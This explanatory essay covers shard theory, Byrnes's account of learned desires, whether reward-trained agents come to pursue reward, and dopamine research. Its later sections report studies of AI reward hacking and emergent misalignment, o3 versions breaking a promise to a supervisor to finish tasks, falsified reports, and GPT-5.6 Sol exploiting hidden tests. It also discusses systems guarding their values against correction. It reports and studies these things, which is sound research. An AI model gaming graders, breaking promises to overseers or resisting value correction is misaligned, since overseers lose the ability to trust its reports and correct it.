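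A person whose shards often conflict might reflect and look for one rule that fits each shard in the situations that activate it. The overview compares this to testing a moral theory against intuitions about particular cases. A rule such as "keep your promises" might serve her friendships, her career and her wish to think well of herself. But fitting the shards in those situations doesn't determine what the rule implies in situations where none of them has applied before. This would be a serious gap for an AI system, because its designers most need to know what it will do in situations unlike its training.

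### From people to AI systems

In December 2022, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan reduced the theory to nine theses. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Agents are well described as collections of shards.
2. Most shards care about concepts in the agent's world model.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that past reward has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent pursues.
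5. Shards that plan strategically will gain control over those that don't.
6. Values depend heavily on the order of experience and rather little on the design of the network.
7. Designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by choosing when to reward it.
8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment.
9. Shard theory is a good model of how people form values.

Only the last of these is purely about people. The claims about reliable shaping and goal misgeneralization are about AI systems, and the rest could apply to either. Chan points out that AI systems might fit the theory even if people don't, because a new network starts with less innate content than a baby. He also thinks the theory would lose much of its credibility if it were wrong about people, which seems right because its main examples are of people.

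Shard theorists expect goal misgeneralization, meaning that AI systems will learn goals that differ from the reward function. They hope to understand these differences well enough to produce a system with good values even with an imperfect reward function.

A simple calculation shows why early rewards could matter so much. Suppose a girl has a football shard and a drawing shard, each with a strength of 1. Every afternoon she picks one activity, with probability proportional to its shard's strength, and that shard gains 1. If she picks football on the first day, the football shard's share of the total strength rises from 50% to about 67%. If both shards had already reached 6, picking football would raise its share only from 50% to about 54%.

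Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The share eventually settles at a level determined by chance, and with these starting strengths every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Two girls with identical reward functions could therefore end up with very different interests. Real learning may not follow this rule, but the example shows how values could depend on the order of experience, even when the reward function favours no particular result.

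Some evidence points to a similar effect in AI systems. Chan cites an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues gave copies of the language model BERT the same further training, but with different random seeds and orders of examples. The copies then generalized differently. This makes it likely that order can matter, but harder to believe that designers can reliably predict the result. Shard theory requires both that order can matter and that designers can reliably predict its effects. Chan considers the claim about reliable shaping fairly controversial, and considers it very controversial to claim that the network's design matters little.

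The theory also predicts that agents will mostly care about things in their world models. An AI system with a diamond shard would want actual diamonds, as it understands them, not just camera images of them. In the series *Shard Theory*, Turner sketches how to train such a system. Its designers would first make sure it had a concept of a diamond, then reward it in varied situations where that concept was likely to guide its behaviour.

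A reader objected that this resembles training AI systems on human ratings, which has produced behaviour that only looks good. For example, one robot hand learned to appear to pick up an object by placing itself in front of the camera. Defenders of the theory replied that a reward strengthens whatever thinking produced the behaviour, which needn't include an intention to deceive. That is correct, but the hand would still become more likely to repeat the trick, with or without that intention.

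*Shard Theory: An Overview* suggests that instilling some human values in an AI system would help, even if the system also acquired many strange ones. The human values could then bargain for what people care about, and even a small share of influence over the future would be worth a lot. But the overview also predicts that capable shards will bypass weaker ones that conflict with them, so some concern for people wouldn't be enough if it were less capable than the system's other motives.

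### What genes contribute

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that shard theory is too close to the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. He cited an analysis of 2,748 publications on twins that covered 17,804 traits. The average heritability of the traits was 0.49, meaning genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. For political values, the figure is about 40%. Growing up in the same family typically made little difference.

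Miller thinks the theory implies that genes build some reward circuits before birth and then matter less as experience accumulates. But many traits become more heritable with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that kind and helpful behaviour becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven. Miller also cites evidence that, throughout the cortex, genes influence patterns of myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up nerve signals. He thinks this directly contradicts the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch.

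Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% himself, and that shard theory is about how genes affect values, not how much. On myelin, Turner replied that genes can influence where it forms without hard-coding how to recognise a dog or how boldly to flirt. Byrnes's version of learning from scratch already allows for innate wiring between brain regions.

Byrnes explains the role of age by arguing that people need time to find ways of living that suit their innate reward functions. He imagines a girl who has a genetic disposition towards authoritarian politics but has never heard an argument for it. She won't be an authoritarian as a child, but she may become one as an adult once she hears those arguments and finds them appealing. The reward function can also change with age, as it does when sex drive increases at puberty.

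These replies deal with the myelin evidence fairly well. On age, they show only that the theory is compatible with the data. They also make heritability much less useful as a test, since Pope says the theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what kind of reward function would make Alice sympathetic to authoritarianism. Until somebody can describe one, the idea that genes act through reward is only a promising outline of an explanation.

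Turner says the mechanics of shard theory could still hold without the assumption about the cortex, but he would have less confidence in them because he would wonder what other influences evolution had produced.

Two other facts may be harder for the theory to explain than heritability. Hormonal changes during pregnancy can make an animal care for her newborn young immediately, even if she has never done so before. The rats that were suddenly short of salt approached a lever they had learned to avoid. One of the theory's developers conceded that both results favour explanations with more innate content, unless he had missed something the theory implied.

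### Imitation, instruction and self-control

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, a 2024 review by the pseudonymous writer ErisApprentice, agrees that human learning often depends on context. Its main criticism is that shard theory describes conditioning and neglects most other ways of learning. People imitate each other from infancy and remember facts they have heard or read. They can also control their impulses from the top down. For example, a man who wants the juice in the office fridge may leave it there because he knows it belongs to a colleague.

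The review makes mistakes about the history of reward research, but none affects its criticisms of shard theory. It credits Milner alone with discovering reward sites in the rat brain and calls him a social scientist. Milner had trained as an engineer, and the social psychologist was Olds, his co-author on the 1954 paper. The review also moves directly from the electrode experiments to dopamine neurons, though researchers connected the two only later.

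A shard theorist could say that the man in the office also has a shard for getting on with colleagues, and that this shard had more influence on his choice. That may be true, but almost any choice could be explained this way afterwards. Turner says the theory rules some things out, such as people becoming timid around sunflowers, because nothing in their past rewards would have produced such a shard. A reader replied that sunflowers might remind someone of calm places in nature, and that one could start from there and invent a history of rewards to explain the timidity. To make a useful prediction, a researcher would need to know a person's past rewards before observing the choice.

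Imitation is harder for shard theory to explain. Self-supervised learning could teach a child to predict how her older sister talks, but it doesn't explain why the child wants to talk the same way. Byrnes's approval reward could explain this. Shard theory is compatible with an innate reward like that, but Pope and Turner don't specify one, so their theory is incomplete on this point rather than wrong.

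The review's point about instruction is related to what the overview calls the theory's largest problem, which is explaining how adults get better at learning from their mistakes. A woman may realise years later that she treated a friend badly, and change, without ever being punished for it. The innate circuits that assign credit have no access to her new understanding. The overview suggests that shards might affect what she thinks about, and so train themselves and each other, but it describes this as "underexplained".

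The review also questions whether strategic shards always gain control, because many people fail to keep to diets. This is a good objection to the strong version of the claim. The review's argument about network design is weaker. It notes that a dog with the same experiences as a person would have very different values, but dogs also have different innate rewards, so this doesn't show that brain design makes the difference.

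### Whether later rewards undo early values

Byrnes mainly disagrees with shard theory about how long early values last. He thinks the innate reward function keeps correcting them throughout life, which is also how he explains why heritability rises with age.

Suppose the girl with two hobbies now enjoys football more, so each afternoon of it adds 2 to its shard, while an afternoon of drawing still adds only 1. Football's share of the total strength will approach 100% in the long run, whatever she did early on. Drawing every day for the first month would only delay this.

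That conclusion depends on her continuing to play football occasionally. Shard theorists reply that if the drawing shard led her to avoid football altogether, the larger reward could never change her preference. People do sometimes protect their values this way, as when they refuse to try heroin, but addicts who intend to quit and then relapse show that they don't always succeed. Which account is more accurate probably depends on how well someone can foresee a reward and how easily she can avoid it.

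An AI system might be much better at both. Shard theorists have suggested that once a very capable system has good values, its programmers could give it control over its own reward function, which it would use to preserve those values. Byrnes points out that human parents, by contrast, can't read their children's thoughts or directly control their rewards, and adults can't rewrite their own brainstems. The plan requires the programmers to know when the system's values are good enough, because the system would protect bad values just as effectively.

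### Shard theory and Byrnes's account compared

| Question | Shard theory | Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| How does the cortex start out? | Without useful content, but with innate large-scale wiring | The same |
| How complicated are the innate reward circuits? | Crude | Intricate, though much simpler than an adult's desires |
| Can innate circuits respond to thoughts? | Shard theorists disagree | Yes, through thought assessors |
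| What decides between plans? | Competing shards that bid for them | An overall verdict on each thought |
| What happens to early values? | They can last if the person avoids rewards that would change them | Later rewards continue to correct them |
| What would make an AI system care about people? | Well-timed rewards that build the right shards | A reward function that nobody yet knows how to write |

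Turner says he knows of no point in neuroscience on which he disagrees with Byrnes, and one reader called shard theory "mostly a sexy name" for Byrnes's ideas. Some of the remaining differences are about words. Byrnes would say "desires" where Pope and Turner say "values". A person may like a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things, and nobody thinks each liking has its own gene. Byrnes objects to calling the innate reward circuits "crude". He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

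The difference that matters most for AI is how much human kindness depends on particular innate circuits. Byrnes takes sociopaths as evidence that these circuits matter, and he won't judge whether rewards could make an AI system friendly until somebody specifies exactly which rewards. That seems reasonable, because shard theory explains how rewards could build values but not which rewards would build concern for people.

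Even people who like the theory find it vague. Chan agrees that researchers should study the separate influences inside an agent, but he isn't convinced shards are the right unit, since he wouldn't know how to find one in a neural network or in himself. Another reviewer thought most of the theory's claims were at least roughly true, but almost none of the true ones were new. He thought earlier work, mainly on active inference, had already described most of them.

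The overview said in August 2022 that the theory was "probably not going to pan out", but that its competitors had little support either. Turner has since written that he got stuck and burned out before getting beyond the introductory material. People who didn't seem to understand the theory told him they already knew it, and he felt he was failing to communicate many of his intuitions. Developing more theory also came to seem less important to him, because he hadn't yet experimentally confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

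## Whether agents trained by reward come to pursue reward

Byrnes and the shard theorists agree that reward shapes what a learner wants. A learner might also come to want the reward itself, a possibility Turner discussed in his July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing its task when it can have only one. He thinks training by reward won't usually produce such an agent.

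### What a reward changes

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make her care about reward. She would come to care about reward more directly if she had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

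The formula for a simple policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly, makes the same point:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a|s) is the probability of the action it took, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward R determines only how far the network moves in that direction. The network does not need R as an input, so the method works even if nothing in the network represents reward.

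Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has so far strengthened decisions that lead to rubbish being put in bins. Pressing the button would change what the robot wants, so less rubbish would end up in bins. A robot that cares about putting rubbish in bins therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

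One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that want anything that always comes with reward. If a robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours a robot that likes red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't aim to do that. The reply shows that selection for high reward doesn't prove that agents will want reward, but it doesn't establish which of the possible goals the robot will learn.

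Theorems also show that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents, because they require far more exploration than a real agent could do; a robot that tried every action at least once, for example, would soon destroy itself.

### Planners that predict their reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

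Suppose binning rubbish gives the robot a reward of 1, and pressing the button would give it 10. If the robot scores plans by the reward its model predicts, it will press the button, even if it has never done so. If it scores them with a learned value function, the button may get a score of 0, because the robot has never been rewarded for pressing it. Turner and his critics can therefore both be right about different designs.

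Strictly speaking, Turner's note excludes the woman with the pizza, because people plan. He thinks the main lessons still apply to planners, though a planner's design will affect which values it develops. He concedes that some people care strongly about reward and many care about it weakly. He guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This guess fits poorly with the claim that people mainly want the things that brought them reward, although pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal.

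### What refusing a drug can show

Byrnes's main evidence that a learned value can override reward is that some people avoid addictive drugs. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he calls this avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration" and says that is why he has never smoked.

The example shows that an agent trained by reward can knowingly turn down a large reward, but not that it is indifferent to its total reward. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 10 on the first day, and illness and lost friendships then give −1 on each of the next 30 days. The total is −20, so an agent that cared only about reward would also refuse the drug if it planned a month ahead. A drug with no later harms would be a better test, but we have only people's guesses about whether they would take it.

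The override also works only for someone who never tries the drug, since the reward from trying it would start to correct her low estimate. An AI system might not be able to protect its values this way during training, because its designers can make it try actions it would otherwise avoid. However, *Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning as they act, while a system whose training has ended only acts. Such a system could take the equivalent of the drug without changing its values.

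Byrnes expects capable systems to protect their desires by default, whether or not their designers intended those desires. An agent working towards a distant goal is usually less likely to reach it if it stops wanting it. He gives the example of a man leading a long disarmament project who turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, because people are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades.

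### Too much updating and too little

In Byrnes's account, people update both their beliefs and their desires throughout life. An AGI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but its designers could limit how much its desires change.

If the desires keep updating, they fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it leads to reward hacking. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, an AGI might force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families. If the updates stop too soon, the system is left with whatever desires it had at that point. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting and links it to goal misgeneralization.

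Suppose an assistant's reward function gives 0.8 for an honest answer and, by mistake, 1 for a flattering one. The assistant starts with a learned value of 0.8 for honesty and 0.2 for flattery, and each attempt at flattery halves the difference between flattery's learned value and its reward. The value of flattery rises to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, so after three attempts the assistant prefers to flatter. If its designers stop the updates after one attempt, it stays honest. But if it had started with a value of 0.9 for changing the subject, which earns nothing, stopping early would have preserved a habit that more training would have removed.

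Machine-learning engineers often stop training early so that a system learns the general pattern in its data and not the noise. Byrnes doubts that this would work here, because the system may learn a different desire before the intended one, and stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people get visibly annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

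Byrnes thinks a different problem with under-sculpting is more serious. Suppose designers find the concept of human flourishing in an AGI's network, make it strongly desirable and then limit further changes. The AGI will later meet situations that fit some parts of the concept and not others. A person in such a situation can think it over and consult her social instincts, but the AGI has none. Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

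One reader replied that Claude, Anthropic's language model, already reasons well about fairly unusual moral cases, using intuitions it got from human writing and later training. The reader also thinks Byrnes gives innate instincts too much credit. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without objecting to slavery, and compassion spread partly through culture and argument. These points are a good reason to think a system could learn useful moral intuitions without human instincts, but they don't show that those intuitions would survive continued training on a flawed reward.

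### When the reward function confuses means with ends

A reward function can misrepresent what people want even when designers learn it from people's sincere choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that can't tell the difference might cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

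Alice's choices depend partly on the future rewards she expects, but a common method of learning a reward function assumes that her choices depend only on the rewards in the options shown to her. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on choices between single steps, this method can recover her value function, which includes expected future rewards, in place of her reward function. With longer sequences of steps, it recovers a mixture of the two.

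They use an agent that moves between three states to show how much damage this can do. The waiting state has a reward of 0, the unpleasant preparation state has −1, and the goal has a large positive reward. The agent can reach the goal only through preparation, and after each visit it has to wait a long time before it can try again.

Suppose the true reward is 100 at the goal, −1 in preparation, and 0 elsewhere, and a full cycle takes 40 steps, with one step in preparation and one at the goal. The agent then earns (100 − 1)/40, or about 2.5 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives preparation a reward of 5 because it usually leads to something good. Under that function, the full cycle earns (100 + 5)/40, or about 2.6 per step, while staying in preparation earns 5. The agent therefore stays in preparation forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

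This agent pursues its reward function perfectly, so the failure doesn't depend on goal misgeneralization. More updating would only fit its desires more closely to the mistake. The example is extreme, though, because it needs a valuable goal that the agent can't visit often and an unpleasant means that it can repeat indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more realistic settings, but their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state case.

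### Early experiments on trained agents

In the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a video game agent with a reward for collecting a coin. The agent instead learned to run to the right, which looked correct in training because the coin was at the right-hand end of the level.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues examined a similar network that had learned to find cheese in the top-right part of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. The researchers found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could redirect the network by changing activity in those parts. This fits the idea that several learned influences shape behavior depending on context. But such a small network could hardly have represented its own reward, so the study couldn't test whether a more capable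 system would pursue reward.

### Language models that learn to cheat

Language models are different because they learn about reward and AI training from text before anyone trains them with reward. In his essay, Turner asked why a young agent would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. He later accepted that this argument is weaker for language models, because training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they can already have.

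*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined whether a model that learns to cheat for reward starts to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of reward hacking in code. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but an internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, which they describe as a possible early warning.

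In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger effect. According to the summary in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable partly prevented this. If so, the same reward can have different effects depending on how the model understands what it is doing, much as Turner's account of the pizza would suggest.

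Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, then tested whether models do what they believe a grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Telling a model directly what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may realise it is being tested. The researchers instead trained copies of each model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents that described what the grader rewards.

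In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Users' preferences had to differ from the grader's because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may assume that users agree. The researchers compared how often each copy used a given style. A model that cares only about users should follow their preference in both cases.

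To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but in three of four it rated the user-pleasing model as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, which is plausible because the model did favour users more than the original had. Still, the result suggests that the method is more reliable for comparing models than for judging one alone.

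They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. These versions had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

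Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

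The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. However, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader wants the task finished didn't make an honest model dishonest. The large effect came from the documents that convinced the late version that the grader rewards honesty, which made it break its promise much less often.

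The researchers also tested models that others had trained to hack rewards. In a test of one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Learning to hack rewards can therefore make a model more sensitive to graders in general, though the effect varies greatly.

These results show that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes earns reward, which a reader of Turner's essay would not expect. They don't show that the model is a reward optimizer in his sense. Breaking the promise completes the task, so the model never has to choose between reward and a completed task in that test. In one example that comes closer to such a choice, a user asked for an odd number, and a late version of o3 gave an even one because it had seen that the grader rewarded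 even numbers. But the researchers selected that example by hand. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a way to protect some other goal.

Newer models also show behaviour aimed at graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

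### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) make a more literal comparison with the brain in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They claim to have found "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models, where a neuron is one number in the model's internal state. The value neurons help to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, and the dopamine neurons help to predict how much its chances have just changed.

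To estimate the TD errors, Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and counted how many of these attempts were correct. The estimated error is:

$$\delta_t = \gamma\,\hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})$$

V̂ is the share of correct attempts. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it. With γ at 1, the error is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the paragraph helped a lot. Xu and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict these errors from the model's internal state. Removing most of the probe's inputs left its predictions about as accurate.

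Xu and colleagues also tested what the value neurons do by setting some of them, 1% of the neurons in a layer, to zero. When they did this in each of four layers separately, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Silencing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. On factual questions, which they tested in only one layer, silencing the value neurons changed accuracy by less than four percentage points. They call this evidence preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with neurons whose outputs are unusually large, and silencing those could disrupt reasoning whatever they represent.

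The probes show that a model's internal state contains information about its chances of success, but not that the model wants to succeed. A student can tell that a proof is going well without caring about it. The value neurons also aren't especially good predictors before the answer begins. They averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while question length alone scored 0.62.

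The comparison with dopamine is weaker still. Experiments on rats showed that a well-timed burst of dopamine can cause learning, but nobody has shown that these neurons train anything in a language model, and the model isn't learning from reward while it writes its answer. Xu and colleagues also left out all errors between −0.3 and 0.3, so their results are little help in judging whether the neurons track small errors. The experiment therefore doesn't justify the name "dopamine neurons", and the finding isn't evidence that language models acquire values as brains do.

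### Whether imitation sets language models apart

Language models learn partly by imitation, which gives some support to Byrnes's view that they differ fundamentally from brain-like AGI. A model that imitates a helpful person may act helpfully without having learned that helping earns reward. During later training, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which helps preserve what it learned by imitation.

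Brains and language models also differ in what reward changes. Byrnes argues in an earlier post, *Reward Is Not Enough*, that the brain has to protect its model of the world from reward. He imagines a camper who wakes to see a huge spider. If the bad experience changed every connection in the camper's brain, he might become less likely to recognise spiders, when he should only become less keen on camping. Training a language model by reward typically adjusts the same network that holds its knowledge, so Byrnes's distinction between beliefs and desires is much harder to apply.

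But in *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says his argument that common reward functions lead to scheming applies equally to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Developers are now doing much more reinforcement learning. The o3 results suggest that a model's motives can start to change well before its competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, since o3 also began by learning to predict text.

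Imitation may even make it easier for a model to pursue reward. The model learns about honesty, graders and how AI systems might please those graders from the same texts. A child learns to like juice years before she hears of dopamine, whereas a language model has learned what a grader is before its first reward. This difference between language models and brains is therefore not a good reason to expect the models to ignore reward.

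Researchers could test Byrnes's claim by giving models the same reward training after different amounts of imitation, then repeating the promise experiment on each. When their beliefs about the grader change, models with more imitation should change their behaviour less if imitation protects them, and more if it mainly teaches them what graders reward.

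## What the alignment theories need dopamine to do

Byrnes and the shard theorists treat dopamine as the main signal through which reward changes what people want. The dispute between TD and ANCCR is about what a single dopamine signal means. Other experiments suggest that there are several such signals, some unrelated to reward, and that dopamine can also change an animal's behavior before the animal has learned anything new. Only some of the claims in the alignment theories depend on what dopamine does.

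### Errors about events that aren't rewarding

If a child expects orange juice but gets apple juice, which she likes just as much, her reward prediction error is zero. She can still learn that the carton contains apple juice. The standard theory assumes that dopamine plays no part in this kind of learning. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews experiments on rats and humans that tested this assumption, and concludes that dopamine bursts carry information beyond value.

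A surprise about flavour could still be a reward error if the brain predicts each kind of reward separately. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with an experiment that used no reward. The researchers played neutral sounds to 14 rats in fixed pairs, A before B and C before D, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and another part of the striatum. At first every sound caused a burst of dopamine. The bursts shrank with repetition, as they would if they signalled novelty. But although the rats had heard all four sounds equally often, the bursts shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict.

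In a second group of five rats, the researchers reversed the order, and the bursts at B and D returned as soon as these sounds came first. In a third group of six, they swapped the pairings, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again at the second sound, which suggests the rats had expected a particular sound, not just any sound.

The swap is the most important of these tests. A TD learner that got a small reward from every new sound could produce much of the earlier pattern, because a predicted reward causes a smaller error. But that learner should not react to the swap, since B and D were equally familiar and so equally rewarding. However, the response to the swap was slow, the researchers measured it in a later time window than the other responses, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

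In the original group, Costa and colleagues then paired B with food, and dopamine at the same sites showed the usual reward errors. When the researchers later played A and C, the six control rats checked the food port more for A, although neither sound had ever come before food. Their dopamine response to A was no larger than their response to C, which the researchers hadn't expected. In the other eight rats, silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, removed the clear preference for A and reduced the dopamine response to it.

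A rat could choose the port this way even if dopamine had not taught it the link between A and B. *Prediction Error*, a 2016 commentary on a similar experiment, suggests that the first sound makes the rat recall the second, and the ordinary reward circuit then responds to the memory. Byrnes's example of ordering cake works much the same way.

Other experiments show that dopamine can affect this kind of learning. Sharpe and colleagues found in 2017 that inhibiting dopamine neurons weakened rats' learning about pairs of neutral cues. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* supports this with experiments in which cues gained associations but no value. However, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) presents evidence that dopamine activity creates representations of value in the areas that receive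 dopamine. A burst might build associations or value, depending on where the dopamine goes and what else the animal is learning.

### Learning to repeat an action

Another kind of error depends on what the animal does:

$$\delta_{\text{action}} = A - \hat A$$

A is 1 for the action the animal takes, and Â is how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a tone predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.8. At a strength of 0.9, the error is 0.1. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, so this rule strengthens any action the mouse repeats.

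Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this signal in the tail, or rear end, of the striatum. Their mice had to choose the left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the reward. The rise shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse repeated its last response to the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar tone, the same movement caused a larger rise. Changes in the size of the reward made no significant difference.

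The researchers then used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice chose. Over a session, the mice came to favour the side they had been choosing when the light came on. The light didn't change their choice on that trial, and the mice didn't seek out or avoid places where they received the light. This is good evidence that the signal affects learning without making anything pleasant or unpleasant.

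In a computer model, a system that learned only from action errors never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A system that learned from reward errors mastered it, and the two systems together learned faster. The researchers also let the reward-trained actor's connections weaken once its errors were small, and control gradually moved to the habit system. The mice showed a similar change. Silencing cells in the tail had little effect early in training, but a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

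The tail may have other functions, since dopamine there also responds to threats such as loud sounds. Greenstreet and colleagues confirmed this response in their mice, and they suggest that separate groups of neurons carry the threat and action-error signals. They also suggest that all movement-related dopamine in the striatum might signal action errors, but that goes well beyond this experiment.

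### Dopamine and present behaviour

In most TD accounts, a mouse licks at a tone because the tone has a high learned value, and dopamine affects the licking only by helping to create that value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this account with data analysis and computational models. The results suggest that dopamine also affects the response directly, and the paper proposes a model in which the same prediction error both updates the value and influences the response.

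Two tones might each have a value of 0.8 to a mouse. One comes when the mouse expects little, with a prior value of 0.1, so the error is 0.7. The other comes when the mouse already expects food, with a prior value of 0.6, so the error is 0.2. If the error directly affects licking, the mouse should lick more at the first tone, although it values both equally. This might explain why mice licked less at a smell when Qian and colleagues gave them unannounced extra water, even though the smell still led to water just as often. If so, researchers can't simply treat licking as a measure of learned value.

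The study is a preprint, and modelling alone can't rule out every other explanation. Fruit flies provide a more direct test, which Byrnes describes in *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* (2021). When experimenters switched certain hunger-related dopamine neurons on and off, the flies started and stopped acting on food preferences they had already learned. Dopamine in the tail of the mouse striatum had no such immediate effect on behaviour, so this effect may differ from one part of the brain to another.

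### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has a broader theory of how dopamine affects present behaviour. He distinguishes liking, the pleasure of a reward, from wanting, the pull of a reward or its cue. In his theory, dopamine gives cues this pull, which he calls incentive salience, without making the reward more pleasant.

Some of his best-known evidence comes from rats in which he and Terry Robinson had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. The rats no longer ate by themselves, but when sugar water reached their tongues, they made the same mouth movements that healthy rats make when they like a taste. Mouth movements are an indirect measure of pleasure, but the result is hard to explain if dopamine is the pleasure. In a podcast interview, *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Mohebi says researchers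 are almost certain that dopamine is not pleasure.

When a lever appears shortly before food, some rats wait at the food port, while others approach the lever and bite it, although pressing it does nothing. Both kinds have learned that the lever predicts food, but the lever itself seems to become attractive only to the lever-biters. In the interview, Namboodiri cites this difference as classic evidence that some forms of learning don't need dopamine.

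In a simplified version of the 2009 model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, the pull of a cue is:

$$W = \kappa r + \gamma V(\text{next})$$

Here r is the reward that the brain has learned to associate with the cue, and κ (kappa) reflects the animal's present state. Normally κ is 1, but it is higher when the animal is hungry, for example, and lower when it is full. Multiplying r by κ can't turn repulsion into attraction, so for cases like the salt-starved rats the model replaces κr with r + log κ. If r is −1 and κ is 10, the result is about +1.3.

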